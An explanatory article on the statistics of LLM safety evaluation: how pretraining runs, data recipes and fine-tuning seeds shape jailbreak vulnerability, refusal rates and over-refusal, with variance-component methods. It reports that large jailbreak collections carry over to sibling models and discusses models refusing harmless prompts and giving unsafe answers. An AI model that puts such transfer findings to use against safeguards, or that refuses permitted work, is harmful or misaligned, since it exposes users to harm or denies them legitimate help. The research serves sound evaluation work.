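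Models from separate pretraining runs seem to refuse through similar internal mechanisms but react differently to individual prompts. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activity differs in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless instructions, and that refusals depend on this signal. In models from different runs, these directions were almost perpendicular, perhaps because each run arranges its internal dimensions differently. After Chang and colleagues rotated one model's dimensions to match another's, its refusal direction also controlled refusals in the other model in 11 of 12 cases. When they then set a model's signal strength on each prompt to that of a model from another run, its vulnerability profile moved about halfway towards the other model's. So about half of the disagreement seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers the refusal signal.

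### What a test of one checkpoint says about other runs

Red teams often report which attack works best against a model. Of the 91 HarmBench templates, the same one worked best against both models in 67 percent of pairs that were copies of the same base model, but in only 27 percent of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

These figures make attack rankings look less stable than they are. Each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts and several may be nearly tied for first place, which is why copies of one base model disagree in a third of cases. Larger leads are more informative. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2 percent of comparisons with a copy of the same base model and 25.3 percent with another run of the same recipe. Even leads above 20 points reversed in 8.9 percent of comparisons between runs. A single checkpoint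 therefore supports the claim that one attack is much stronger than another, but not a detailed ranking.

Failures on individual prompts also carry over only partly between models. When at least 90 percent of a model's responses to a prompt were not refusals, the same was true for a copy of the same base model in 75.0 percent of cases, for models from other runs of the recipe in 60.9 percent, and for models from other recipes in 58.7 percent. Two models from different runs of one recipe behaved in opposite ways on only about 7 of 3,211 prompts, with one refusing at most 10 percent of the time and the other at least 90 percent.

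A large collection of jailbreaks carries over to another model much better than any single one. Chang and colleagues selected the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, then measured their success rate on separate responses so that lucky draws would not inflate the result. These prompts succeeded 93 percent as often against models from another run of the same recipe as against the original model. Someone who collects several hundred successful jailbreaks on one model can therefore expect most of their overall strength to carry over to such models, even if the best individual prompts change.

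The remaining differences are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues stored the profile of one model and used the other as a test case. They matched each test case to the stored profile it correlated with most closely, which identified the correct run in all 75 cases. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matches were still correct 98 percent of the time. The data recipe was much harder to recognise. When they tested models from a run that had not contributed to the stored profiles, they identified the recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with about two expected from guessing.

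### Does the result hold for other models, safety data and labels?

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models pretrained on the main recipe.

| Parameters | Same base model | Different runs | Average non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 78% |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 49% |

The pretraining run had a large effect at every size. Chang and colleagues had expected the effect to shrink steadily as models grew, but it was about the same at 150 and 300 million parameters and somewhat smaller at one billion. The small models complied with most jailbreaks, which leaves less variation between prompts and can lower the correlations by itself. We therefore can't predict from these three sizes what happens in much larger models. Testing that would take a lot of computation. In an earlier study that Chang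 and colleagues cite, one pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

A more serious limitation of the result appeared when the safety data changed. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and trained the three base models of the main recipe again. Among the new models, the pattern held, with correlations of 0.966 for copies of one base model and 0.788 for different runs. But across the two sets of safety data, copies of the same base model correlated at only 0.558, and different base models at 0.470.

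Overall, new safety data changed the vulnerability profile more than a new pretraining run did. Almost all of this change was on the WildJailbreak prompts, where copies of one base model correlated at 0.390 across the two sets of safety data. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement didn't, which probably explains much of the drop. On the HarmBench prompts, such copies correlated at 0.821, higher than the 0.773 for different pretraining runs with identical safety training. So a base model's weaknesses can persist through different safety training, but perhaps not on the kinds of attack that the training covers directly.

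The change also made the pretraining run harder to identify. Chang and colleagues still matched all 12 models with the new safety data to the correct run when they used every prompt, but by small margins. With 50 prompts, they were right only 14 percent of the time.

Copies of one base model write very similar responses, so the judge may mislabel them in the same way and make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one or how the judge had labelled it. With their labels, and without correction for sampling noise, copies of one base model correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. The difference of 0.156 has a 95 percent interval from 0.036 to 0.294, which confirms that the effect exists but leaves its size uncertain. The effect also appeared with a second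 automated judge.

### When a family name hides the lineage

A released model's name often doesn't identify the weights it came from. Chang and colleagues found this when they tried to reproduce the safety training of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2. They started from the weights named in the model's documentation. Their copy's refusal rates were within 3 points of the original's on all seven prompt sources, but its vulnerability profile correlated with the original's at only 0.81, compared with 0.93 between two of their own copies.

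They compared weights and found that Ai2 had fine-tuned its model from a different branch of the same repository. When they started from that branch, the correlation rose to 0.95. They could not have found the mistake from the average scores alone. The result also fits a study by Lu and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues cite. In that study, branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1 percent of the data differed in their refusal behavior after identical further training.

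Family names can also be misleading when one company builds on another's model. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so a survey that sorts models by name puts it in a different family from its ancestor.

### Are models in the same family equally safe?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tests 21 open models on four benchmarks, measuring how often each model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to toxic ones. It reports that both rates vary less within model families than between them.

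Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one model is reasonably representative of its family, at least for the generations they tested. Their evidence comes mainly from tests of two model families on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hate speech against demographic groups. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 6.62 to 8.61 percent, while the rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 percent. The Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation.

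They checked this with an analysis of variance. For families with m models each, the test statistic is

F = m × (variance of the family means) / (average variance within families)

The F statistic is about 1 on average if model family makes no difference. Al Hasan and Biswas obtained 5.73 for unnecessary refusals (p = 0.07) and 3.42 for unsafe answers (p = 0.14). Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

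We would expect p-values like these from six models in two families. If each family had three models, the estimated intraclass correlation, (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 3), is 0.61 for unnecessary refusals and 0.45 for unsafe answers. But the 95 percent interval for both runs from zero to above 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from families whose members have nothing in common to families whose members are practically identical.

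The low variation in unsafe answers is also less impressive than it looks, because rates so close to zero have almost no room to vary. Other families have changed a great deal between generations. In Ford and colleagues' comparison, the standard refusals common in GPT-4o had almost disappeared in GPT-5.

Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training objectives explain the stability better than architecture does. This is plausible, but their data cannot separate these explanations, because models from one developer usually have similar architecture, pretraining data and post-training. There is some evidence that later training can outweigh ancestry. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and some toxic ones, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model gave unsafe answers to 29.71 percent of the toxic prompts, compared with 0.16 percent for Alibaba's own Qwen-2.5-7B.

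Models in a family could have different vulnerabilities even if the family's average score were stable. In the models that Chang and colleagues studied, separate training runs that used the same recipe often had similar average scores but failed on different prompts. A tester who wants to know which jailbreaks work on the next model in a family has to test that model.

### Inferring descent from a model's outputs

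When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, its outputs can provide clues. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted a method from population genetics to draw family trees of language models. Geneticists compare populations by how common each variant of a gene is. *PhyloLM* treats a model as a population, an unfinished piece of text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant.

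They cut off lines of mathematical text or computer code at a random point and asked each model to continue them. With 128 pieces of text and 32 continuations of each, a model needs 4,096 short queries. Models divide words into tokens differently, so Yax and colleagues compared only the first four characters of each continuation. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

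where P(a|g) is the share of a model's continuations of text g that begin with the characters a, and each sum runs over all texts and continuations. Suppose model 1 continues a text in one way 80 percent of the time and in another way 20 percent of the time. If the shares for model 2 are 60 and 40 percent, then

S = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.94

If model 2 has the opposite preference from model 1, with 20 and 80 percent, S falls to 0.47. The genetic distance is −log S, which is zero for identical models. A standard algorithm then arranges the models in a tree so that the branch lengths between them match these distances as closely as possible.

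Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public. With mathematical text, the inferred family tree matched the true one. With code, the branches were correct but the algorithm put the common ancestor in the wrong position. They then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. Most of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models grouped with their own families.

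Models from the Falcon, OPT and Pythia families were more mixed. None of these families descends from another, but Yax and colleagues point out that several of the models were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Similar outputs can therefore come from similar data as well as from shared weights, and the two would look the same in a family tree.

Chang and colleagues could distinguish pretraining runs on identical data because they measured refusals on thousands of jailbreaks. Yax and colleagues used ordinary text and did not test whether their method, PhyloLM, could separate such runs. A 2023 study cited by Chang and colleagues had already traced ancestry from behaviour by matching fine-tuned models to their base models. PhyloLM added a distance between any two models, which can be used to build a tree.

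### Why 50 related models are not 50 observations

Thousands of public models descend from a few popular base models, so it's easy to assemble a large sample that provides little independent evidence. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average safety of models pretrained with a certain recipe, and tests 50 fine-tuned copies of one base model. If that base model happens to be unusually safe, the 50 copies will tend to be too.

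Let σ² be the variance of a single model's score and ρ the correlation between the scores of any two models in the sample. The variance of a sum of n scores consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent models it would be σ² / n. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise mean:

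effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Chang and colleagues estimated that average scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points between base models trained with the same recipe, and that new safety-training seeds contribute a separate standard deviation of 2.1 points. A realistic value for ρ, the correlation between copies of one base model, is therefore 2.7² / (2.7² + 2.1²) = 0.62.

| Copies of one base model | Effective number of independent models |
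|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 50 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.61 |

Fifty copies thus provide as much information as 1.6 independent models, less than two models from separate pretraining runs would. The evaluator might not notice the problem, because the scores of the 50 copies would have a standard deviation of only about 2.1 points, which suggests a standard error of 2.1 / √50 = 0.3 points. The real standard error is √(2.7² + 2.1² / 50) = 2.7 points, nine times as large.

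The value of 0.62 applies to average scores after identical safety training and is separate from the 0.984 correlation between vulnerability profiles. Public fine-tuned models differ much more in their later training, which would usually lower ρ. With a ρ of 0.2, the 50 copies would count as 4.6 independent models, and adding more copies could not raise that number above 5.

None of this applies to claims about fine-tuning this one base model, for which each copy still counts as a separate observation.

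When a survey mixes closely related models with unrelated ones, averaging the related models first can make the result more informative about models in general. Suppose a survey includes the same 50 copies and ten unrelated models, all with the same variance. If every model counts equally, the copies dominate the average, and the survey is only as informative as 2.3 independent models. If the evaluator first averages the copies and then counts that average as one model among eleven, the survey is as informative as 11.4 independent models.

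This problem also affects correlations between two measurements. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers, and concluded that knowing one is almost no help in predicting the other. With 21 independent models, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.46 to 0.41. But several of the models are related. If the 21 carried only as much information as ten independent models, the interval would widen to between −0.65 and 0.61, which includes strong correlations in either direction.

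### How linguists deal with related languages

Linguists have the same difficulty when they look for general patterns in grammar. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all inherited grammatical gender from Latin. If a researcher counts them as three separate examples of gender occurring with some other inherited feature, the researcher has counted the same inheritance three times.

The simplest solution is to select one language from each family, which removes the strongest dependence but discards data. Researchers can instead keep all the languages and give each family its own random effect in a statistical model, so that they don't mistake differences between families for differences between independent languages. If they know the family tree, they can also assume a higher correlation between languages that separated recently than between those that separated long ago.

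Each approach works for language models too. An evaluator can select one model per pretraining run, add a random effect for each run, or set the expected correlation between two models according to how much training they share. Yax and colleagues used a related safeguard when they predicted benchmark scores from their genetic distances. Scores within a family tend to be similar, so they left out one family at a time, fitted the prediction on the others, and tested it on the omitted family. The predicted and actual scores still correlated at 0.68 on average. If they had left out only one model at a time, its close relatives would have remained in the data and made the prediction look more accurate than it was.

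A family tree doesn't capture every connection between models. A developer can train a model on text written by a competitor's model, or merge the weights of two models into one that has two parents. The similarity scores of Yax and colleagues could reflect such connections even when nobody has documented them. But the scores are based on how models continue mathematical text and code, and models that continue an equation in the same way may still refuse different requests.

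## Nested experiments that separate the sources

To measure how much the data, the pretraining run and the fine-tuning run each contribute to a safety score, a researcher has to repeat all three and record which data recipe and base model each fine-tuned model came from. Chang and colleagues did this with their 150 models, using 25 data recipes, three base models per recipe and two fine-tuning runs per base model. They mainly compared the models' vulnerability profiles, but the same design also splits the variance of the average scores into its components.

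### A score as a sum of deviations

A nested analysis treats every score as a sum of five parts:

score = μ + D + B + F + E

Here μ is the mean score over all recipes. D is a recipe's mean minus μ, B is a base model's mean minus its recipe's mean, and F is a fine-tuning run's mean minus its base model's mean. E is the sampling noise in one evaluation. Suppose μ is 50 percent, the recipe adds 3 points, the base model subtracts 2, the fine-tuning run adds 1 and sampling adds 0.5. The evaluator sees only the total score of 52.5 percent.

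The analysis estimates the variance of each part, σ²(D), σ²(B), σ²(F) and σ²(E), and each estimate needs its own comparison.

| Part | What the researcher compares | Minimum repetition |
|---|---|---|
| E, sampling | Responses of one model to the same prompt | Two responses per prompt |
| F, fine-tuning run | Models fine-tuned from the same base model | Two runs per base model |
| B, base model | Averages for base models pretrained on the same recipe | Two base models per recipe |
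| D, data recipe | Averages for different recipes | Two recipes |

Every comparison except the sampling one also includes variation from the levels below it. The analysis therefore works upwards, estimating the lowest component first and subtracting its contribution from the variation at the level above. This is why *Eigenvalue distributions of variance components estimators in high-dimensional random effects models* (2016) defines a balanced nested design as one with at least two units at every level and the same number of units below each unit at a given level.

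### Why one run per base model is not enough

If Chang and colleagues had fine-tuned each base model only once, each score would contain B and F only as a sum. The variance between the three scores from one recipe would be σ²(B) + σ²(F) + σ²(E), and no calculation could separate the terms. With the estimates they actually obtained, the three scores would have had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. We would expect the same figure if base models varied by 2.7 points and fine-tuning runs by 2.1, if those two values were swapped, or if all base models were equally safe and only fine-tuning mattered.

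Knowing the main source of variation helps a developer decide how to fix a model that scores poorly. If fine-tuning causes most of the variation, another fine-tuning run may fix the problem cheaply. If the base model causes most of it, the developer may have to pretrain again.

For some purposes, the sum of the three variances is enough. When each base model has one fine-tuned version, for example, the uncertainty in a recipe's average depends only on this sum, and a design with single runs measures it correctly.

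The same difficulty arises at the lowest level of any design, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, runs each combination of system, question and judge three times. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, collected 14,400 scores but only one per combination of writer, task and scoring method. It therefore had to count the effect specific to each combination as error, and adding more writers would not have solved this.

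Chang and colleagues have only one score per model, but it is an average over 20 responses to every prompt. They can estimate the sampling variance from the differences between those responses, so they did not need to run the whole evaluation twice.

### Expected mean squares

An analysis of variance computes a *mean square* for each level: the sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations in the sum. Suppose there are *a* recipes, *b* base models per recipe, *c* fine-tuning runs per base model and *n* evaluations of each resulting model.

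| Level | How to calculate the mean square (MS) | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | bcn × variance of recipe means | a − 1 | σ²(E) + nσ²(F) + cnσ²(B) + bcnσ²(D) |
| Base model | cn × variance of base-model means within a recipe | a(b − 1) | σ²(E) + nσ²(F) + cnσ²(B) |
| Fine-tuning run | n × variance of run means within a base model | ab(c − 1) | σ²(E) + nσ²(F) |
| Sampling | variance of scores within a run | abc(n − 1) | σ²(E) |

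For every level below the recipe, the researcher averages the variances over all groups.

The expected values follow from the rule for the variance of a mean. The average for a base model combines c runs and cn evaluations, so averages for base models of one recipe have a variance of σ²(B) + σ²(F)/c + σ²(E)/(cn). Multiplying this variance by cn gives the expected mean square in the table.

Each expected value contains everything in the row below plus one new term. Subtracting neighbouring mean squares isolates that term:

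σ²(F) = (MS for runs − MS for sampling) / n

σ²(B) = (MS for base models − MS for runs) / (cn)

σ²(D) = (MS for recipes − MS for base models) / (bcn)

The eight invented scores given at the start for base models A and B have mean squares of 128 for base models, 16 for runs and 8 for sampling. The formulas then give variance components of 28, 4 and 8, as before. If each base model has only one run (c = 1), the runs have no degrees of freedom, so there is no mean square for runs to subtract from the one for base models.

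Textbooks often use mean squares to test whether an effect exists. Gelman uses them to estimate how large each component is. That is more useful here because few people doubt that training seeds change a score, but we need to know by how much.

### Variance components of the 150 models

In Chang and colleagues' grid, a = 25, b = 3, c = 2 and n = 1. Each score is an average non-refusal rate on 3,212 jailbreaks. The paper gives a rounded standard deviation for each source, and the mean squares follow from these figures.

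| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 points | 12.25 | 24 | 92.5 |
| Base model | 2.7 points | 7.29 | 50 | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuning run | 2.1 points | 4.41 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Sampling | 0.15 points | 0.02 | | |

We can check the calculation by working backward. The base-model component is (19.0 − 4.4) / 2 = 7.3, and the recipe component is (92.5 − 19.0) / 6 = 12.25. The paper also lists the average score for each of the 25 recipes. The variance of these averages is 15.4, and multiplying it by the six models per recipe gives the same mean square of 92.5.

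The recipe accounts for 51 percent of the variance, the base model for 31 percent and the fine-tuning run for 18 percent. Chang and colleagues found that their judge labels many refusals as compliance, so they also calculated the shares after correcting the scores for this error. The corrected shares were 49 percent for the recipe (95 percent interval 12 to 70), 32 percent for the base model (16 to 59) and 19 percent for the fine-tuning run (11 to 37).

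These intervals are too wide to rank the sources. Base models almost certainly differ in average safety, since the mean square for base models is 4.3 times that for fine-tuning runs, and the two would be about equal if base models made no difference. But there is only weak evidence for Chang and colleagues' prediction that the base model would contribute more variance than the fine-tuning seed. The difference between the two components was 3.1 squared points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.9, which includes zero.

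The recipe component exceeds the base model component largely because of one recipe. Its models, trained on the top 3 percent of documents as ranked by a classifier, failed to refuse 66.4 percent of the time on average, while the averages for the other 24 recipes range from 46.4 to 57.6 percent. Without this recipe, the recipe mean square falls from 92.5 to about 46. If the other components stay the same, the recipe component falls from 12.25 to about 4.5, and its share from 51 to 28 percent, below the 45 percent for the base model. The outlier also helps explain the wide intervals, which the researchers calculated by drawing samples of 25 recipes at random with replacement. About 36 percent of such samples leave it out.

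The ranking also changes with the judge and the prompts.

| Prompts and label | Data recipe | Base model | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main judge's refusal label | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Jailbreaks, main judge's harmfulness label | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| Jailbreaks, second judge's refusal label | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Jailbreaks, only responses on which both judges agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
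| Plain harmful requests, main judge | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% |

Only the results for harmless requests support a firm ranking of the sources. On these prompts, the interval for the base model's share of the variance is 50 to 89 percent, while the interval for the data recipe's share is 0 to 30 percent. The base model also clearly contributes more than the fine-tuning seed. For harmful requests, the data recipe may be the largest source of variance in average scores, but this experiment does not establish that.

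The fine-tuning component includes the effects of both example order and rounding differences. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same seeds, the average scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.0 points. Those changes imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for a single run, including sampling noise. The corresponding variance is only about 4 percent of the fine-tuning variance, so nearly all of the 2.1-point fine-tuning component comes from the order of the examples.

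### When an estimated component is negative

Subtracting mean squares can produce a negative variance estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. This happens with the 12 models that Chang and colleagues trained with their main recipe.

| Base model | Scores under four fine-tuning seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9, 47.5, 51.2, 46.9 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 48.2, 50.6, 49.7, 46.8 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 46.3, 49.5, 51.0, 50.8 | 49.4 |

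The mean square is 1.06 for base models and 3.74 for fine-tuning runs, so the estimate of σ²(B) is (1.06 − 3.74) / 4 = −0.67. The estimate is negative because the three base models' averages are closer together than they would usually be from fine-tuning noise alone.

Three base models are too few to tell whether the choice of base model affects the average. An experiment of this size would give a negative estimate about 60 percent of the time if the effect were zero, and about 12 percent of the time if the true components were those of the full grid. Assuming normal distributions, the 95 percent interval for σ²(B) divided by σ²(F) runs from zero to 2.5, which includes the full grid's value of about 1.7.

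Negative estimates of variance components are common in small experiments. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cites earlier work showing that when the true component is just above zero, an experiment with fewer than 5 treatments and fewer than 25 replicates has a high chance of producing a negative estimate.

Statisticians disagree about how to handle negative variance estimates. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows the textbook practice of setting them to zero. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), on nested experiments in computer performance, removes the affected level from the analysis. *Randomization-based models for experiments* notes that some statisticians recommend keeping the negative value because this controls the error rates of significance tests. Mondal and Patra (2026), in *Estimating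 ratio of variance components in a balanced one-way random effect model*, show that another estimator of the ratio of two components has lower expected error than the usual one.

Removing the level can be dangerous in a safety comparison because it treats the 12 scores above as independent measurements of the recipe, which gives the recipe's average a standard error of 0.5 points. With the components from the full grid, the correct figure is √(7.29 / 3 + 4.41 / 12) = 1.7 points. Setting the estimate to zero has the same effect if the researcher then uses it to calculate a standard error. If many small studies replace their negative estimates with zeros and keep their positive ones, their average estimate will also be too high. It is better to report the negative estimate with its interval, which here shows how little three base models can establish.

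### Why sampling noise looks negligible

Sampling accounts for only 0.1 percent of the variance in the grid, mostly because the test is so large. Each average covers about 64,000 responses (20 for each of 3,212 prompts), so nearly all the random variation cancels out.

To apply the figure to another test, we need the variance of a single response. Wang recommends working with this quantity because, unlike the variance of an average over several runs, it does not depend on the number of runs. A standard deviation of 0.15 points is 0.0015 as a proportion, so the variance per response is

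0.0015² × 64,240 = 0.145

Dividing 0.145 by the number of responses in a smaller test and taking the square root gives that test's sampling noise. With 100 prompts answered once each, the noise is √(0.145 / 100) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. This assumes a similar mix of prompts and the same temperature.

| Test | Standard deviation from sampling | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,212 prompts, 20 responses each | 0.15 points | 0.1% |
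| 3,212 prompts, 1 response each | 0.7 points | 2% |
| 440 prompts, 1 response each | 1.8 points | 12% |
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 3.8 points | 38% |

On the smallest test, sampling would contribute more variance than the data recipe. An evaluator who ran 100 prompts once because sampling explained almost none of the variation between these 150 models would be making a serious mistake. With thousands of prompts and 20 responses to each, however, collecting more responses would barely improve a comparison between recipes, because 2.7 points of variation between base models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs would remain.

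Each share in the table is calculated with the other three components held fixed. This is only an approximation, because the differences between models also depend on which prompts are in a small test.

### How often a model fails and which prompts it fails on

Among the 12 models with the negative estimate, average scores showed no sign of a base-model effect, but vulnerability profiles correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a base model and only 0.811 between models that did not. In the full grid, the data recipe had the largest estimated share of variance in average scores, even though changing the recipe hardly changed which prompts a model failed on.

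Both can be true because an equal shift on every prompt changes the average but not the correlation, while opposite shifts on different prompts can cancel out in the average and still lower the correlation.

We can estimate the size of both kinds of change. In models trained on the main recipe, the true non-refusal rates have a variance of about 0.115 across prompts, after subtracting sampling noise. In the full grid, the two correlations average 0.984 and 0.811. The difference, 0.173, is roughly the share of a profile's variance that comes from the base model. The base model's prompt-specific effects therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.173 × 0.115) = 0.14, or 14 points. The same calculation applies to the recipe, using the drop from 0.811 to 0.779, and to the fine-tuning run, using the drop from 1 to 0.984.

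| Source | Typical shift in the average | Typical further change on a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| Base model | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Fine-tuning run | 2.1 points | 4 points |

These figures are rough because they treat Pearson correlations as intraclass correlations and apply the variance from one recipe to all 25, but they explain the contrast. A 14-point change on each prompt is large, yet if the changes were independent between prompts, they would shift an average over 3,212 prompts by only 14 / √3212 = 0.25 points. In a test of 100 prompts, the shift would be 1.4 points, and the base model would seem to affect the average more than it does here.

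Sampling noise also matters much more for profiles than for averages, because each rate in a profile is based on only 20 responses. Chang and colleagues calculated that when one model's measured profile is used to represent its recipe, about 24 percent of the profile's variance is noise. The base model accounted for two thirds of that noise, sampling for just over a quarter and the fine-tuning seed for the remaining 6 percent.

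It is less clear why some recipes produce models that comply more often overall. Chang and colleagues found that recipes whose models scored higher on ten ordinary benchmarks tended to have lower non-refusal rates on jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.41 over the 25 recipes. Better pretraining data may therefore help a model learn more from the same safety training. However, they calculated no interval for this correlation, and the outlying recipe may account for much of it.

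### Adding a checkpoint level

Chang and colleagues evaluated only the final model of each fine-tuning run, so their components say nothing about movement between checkpoints. Measuring this requires several checkpoints from every run, with the scores split like this:

score = μ + variant + run + trend + checkpoint deviation + noise

A "variant" is whatever the researcher compares, such as a data recipe or a training method, and runs are nested in variants. The trend over training steps needs separate treatment because it is crossed with the runs. If every run saves checkpoints at the same steps, all the scores at step 100 share the average progress made by then. Only the deviation from this trend is specific to one checkpoint of one run.

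*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a design of this kind. Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into separate features that researchers hope to interpret. Chanin's scores measure the quality of these tools rather than the safety of a language model, so only his design is relevant to safety evaluation, not his percentages.

He trained four variants of a sparse autoencoder that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. He discarded the earliest part of training, which left nine snapshots from each run and 108 scores on each of 34 quality metrics. For each metric, he calculated the variance of the four variant averages, the variance of the seed averages within a variant, and the variance of the snapshots within a run. He then expressed each variance as a share of their sum.

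These shares aren't yet variance components, because he did not subtract the noise that the lower levels contribute to each average. A seed average combines nine snapshots, and a variant average combines three seeds and 27 snapshots. If the snapshots varied independently and had no trend, the three variances would estimate

variance of snapshots = σ²(snapshot)

variance of seed averages = σ²(seed) + σ²(snapshot) / 9

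variance of variant averages = σ²(variant) + σ²(seed) / 3 + σ²(snapshot) / 27

Even if neither the variant nor the seed had any effect, the seed would therefore get a share of about 10 percent and the variant about 3 percent. The table shows how much the subtraction changes the results for three metrics, with negative components set to zero. Two metrics, sae-probes and sparse probing, measure how well a single feature can classify text. The third, RAVEL disentangle, measures how well features separate related facts.

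| Metric | Published shares: variant, seed, snapshot | Shares after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 27%, 8%, 65% | 27%, 1%, 72% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25%, 26%, 49% | 19%, 24%, 57% |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 5%, 71%, 24% | 0%, 74%, 26% |

The two probing tests measure nearly the same thing, but the seed accounts for almost none of the variance in one and about three quarters in the other. Chanin suggests that sae-probes is more reliable because it uses more datasets and a better way of fitting the classifier. The amount of variation between training runs therefore depends on the test as well as on the runs themselves.

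Chanin simulated pure noise to see how large the variant's share of the variation could get by chance. It exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations, so he treats seven metrics above that level as reliably distinguishing the variants. But his simulation gave every score its own independent noise and included no differences between seeds. When seeds matter a lot, variant averages can differ substantially because each variant has only three runs. If the seed caused all the variation, the variant's expected share would be around 25 percent even though the variants were identical.

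A fairer test compares the variants with the seeds. For three seeds per variant, the statistic is

F = 3 × (variance of variant averages) / (variance of seed averages within a variant)

This gives about 10 (p < 0.01) for sae-probes and 2.9 (p ≈ 0.1) for RAVEL disentangle, one of the seven metrics above 20 percent. The evidence that RAVEL disentangle can distinguish the variants is therefore much weaker than the simulation suggests.

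The trend causes a different problem. Reconstruction error, the most basic measure of an autoencoder's quality, fell steadily during training. Its published shares are 39 percent for the variant, zero for the seed and 61 percent for the snapshots, and the subtraction would give the seed a negative component. Much of the variance between snapshots comes from improvement that every run shares. This improvement does not make the runs' averages differ, so subtracting a ninth of that variance removes too much. Chanin acknowledges that his snapshot term includes real improvement. A researcher can avoid the problem by first subtracting the average score of all runs at each step.

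The snapshot term also includes evaluation noise, because each snapshot has only one score per metric. Chanin measured this noise separately by evaluating a fixed autoencoder five times with different seeds. In a safety evaluation, sampling several responses to each prompt would measure the noise, as it did for the 150 models.

Fraser and colleagues' experiment on SORRY-Bench already has most of the structure that a nested experiment on safety scores would need, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and a checkpoint after each of five epochs. It could separate differences between seeds from irregular changes between epochs. It could not separate the effect of the base model from that of its pretraining data, because the two starting models come from different developers and each has only one pretraining run. More checkpoints would be easy to save, since a single run produces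 all of them, but they would not solve this problem because they add no new seeds, pretraining runs or base models.

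## Judges, prompts and incomplete data

Most safety tests use the same prompts and the same judge for all models, so prompts and judges are crossed with the models, not nested in them. If the judge mislabels one lineage's responses more often than another's, a purely nested analysis counts those errors as a difference between the lineages.

### Why more prompts do not correct a judge

Suppose two judges label the same responses from two models and mark these percentages as unsafe:

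| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Model B | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Mean | 22 | 28 | 25 |

Judge 2 marks more responses as unsafe than judge 1, by 6 points on average. The increase is 10 points for model A but only 2 for model B, so A looks safer with judge 1 and B looks safer with judge 2. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and judge. If judge 2 had added the same amount to both scores, the difference between the models would not have changed.

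Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed for exams with several markers, puts all such interactions into one equation:

score = μ + M + P + J + MP + MJ + PJ + MPJ + E

M, P and J are the average effects of the model, the prompt and the judge. MP is a model's extra tendency to fail on a particular prompt, MJ is a judge's extra strictness with a particular model, and PJ is a judge's extra strictness on a particular prompt. MPJ is the effect specific to one combination of all three, and E is the noise between repeats of that combination.

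When all models share the same prompts and judges, P, J and PJ cancel in a comparison. With p prompts, j judges and r runs of each combination, the error variance of a model's average relative to the other models is

σ²(MP) / p + σ²(MJ) / j + σ²(MPJ) / (p × j) + σ²(E) / (p × j × r)

The number of prompts does not appear in the MJ term because a judge that is too strict with one model will also be too strict with that model on new prompts. Only adding more judges can average this error out.

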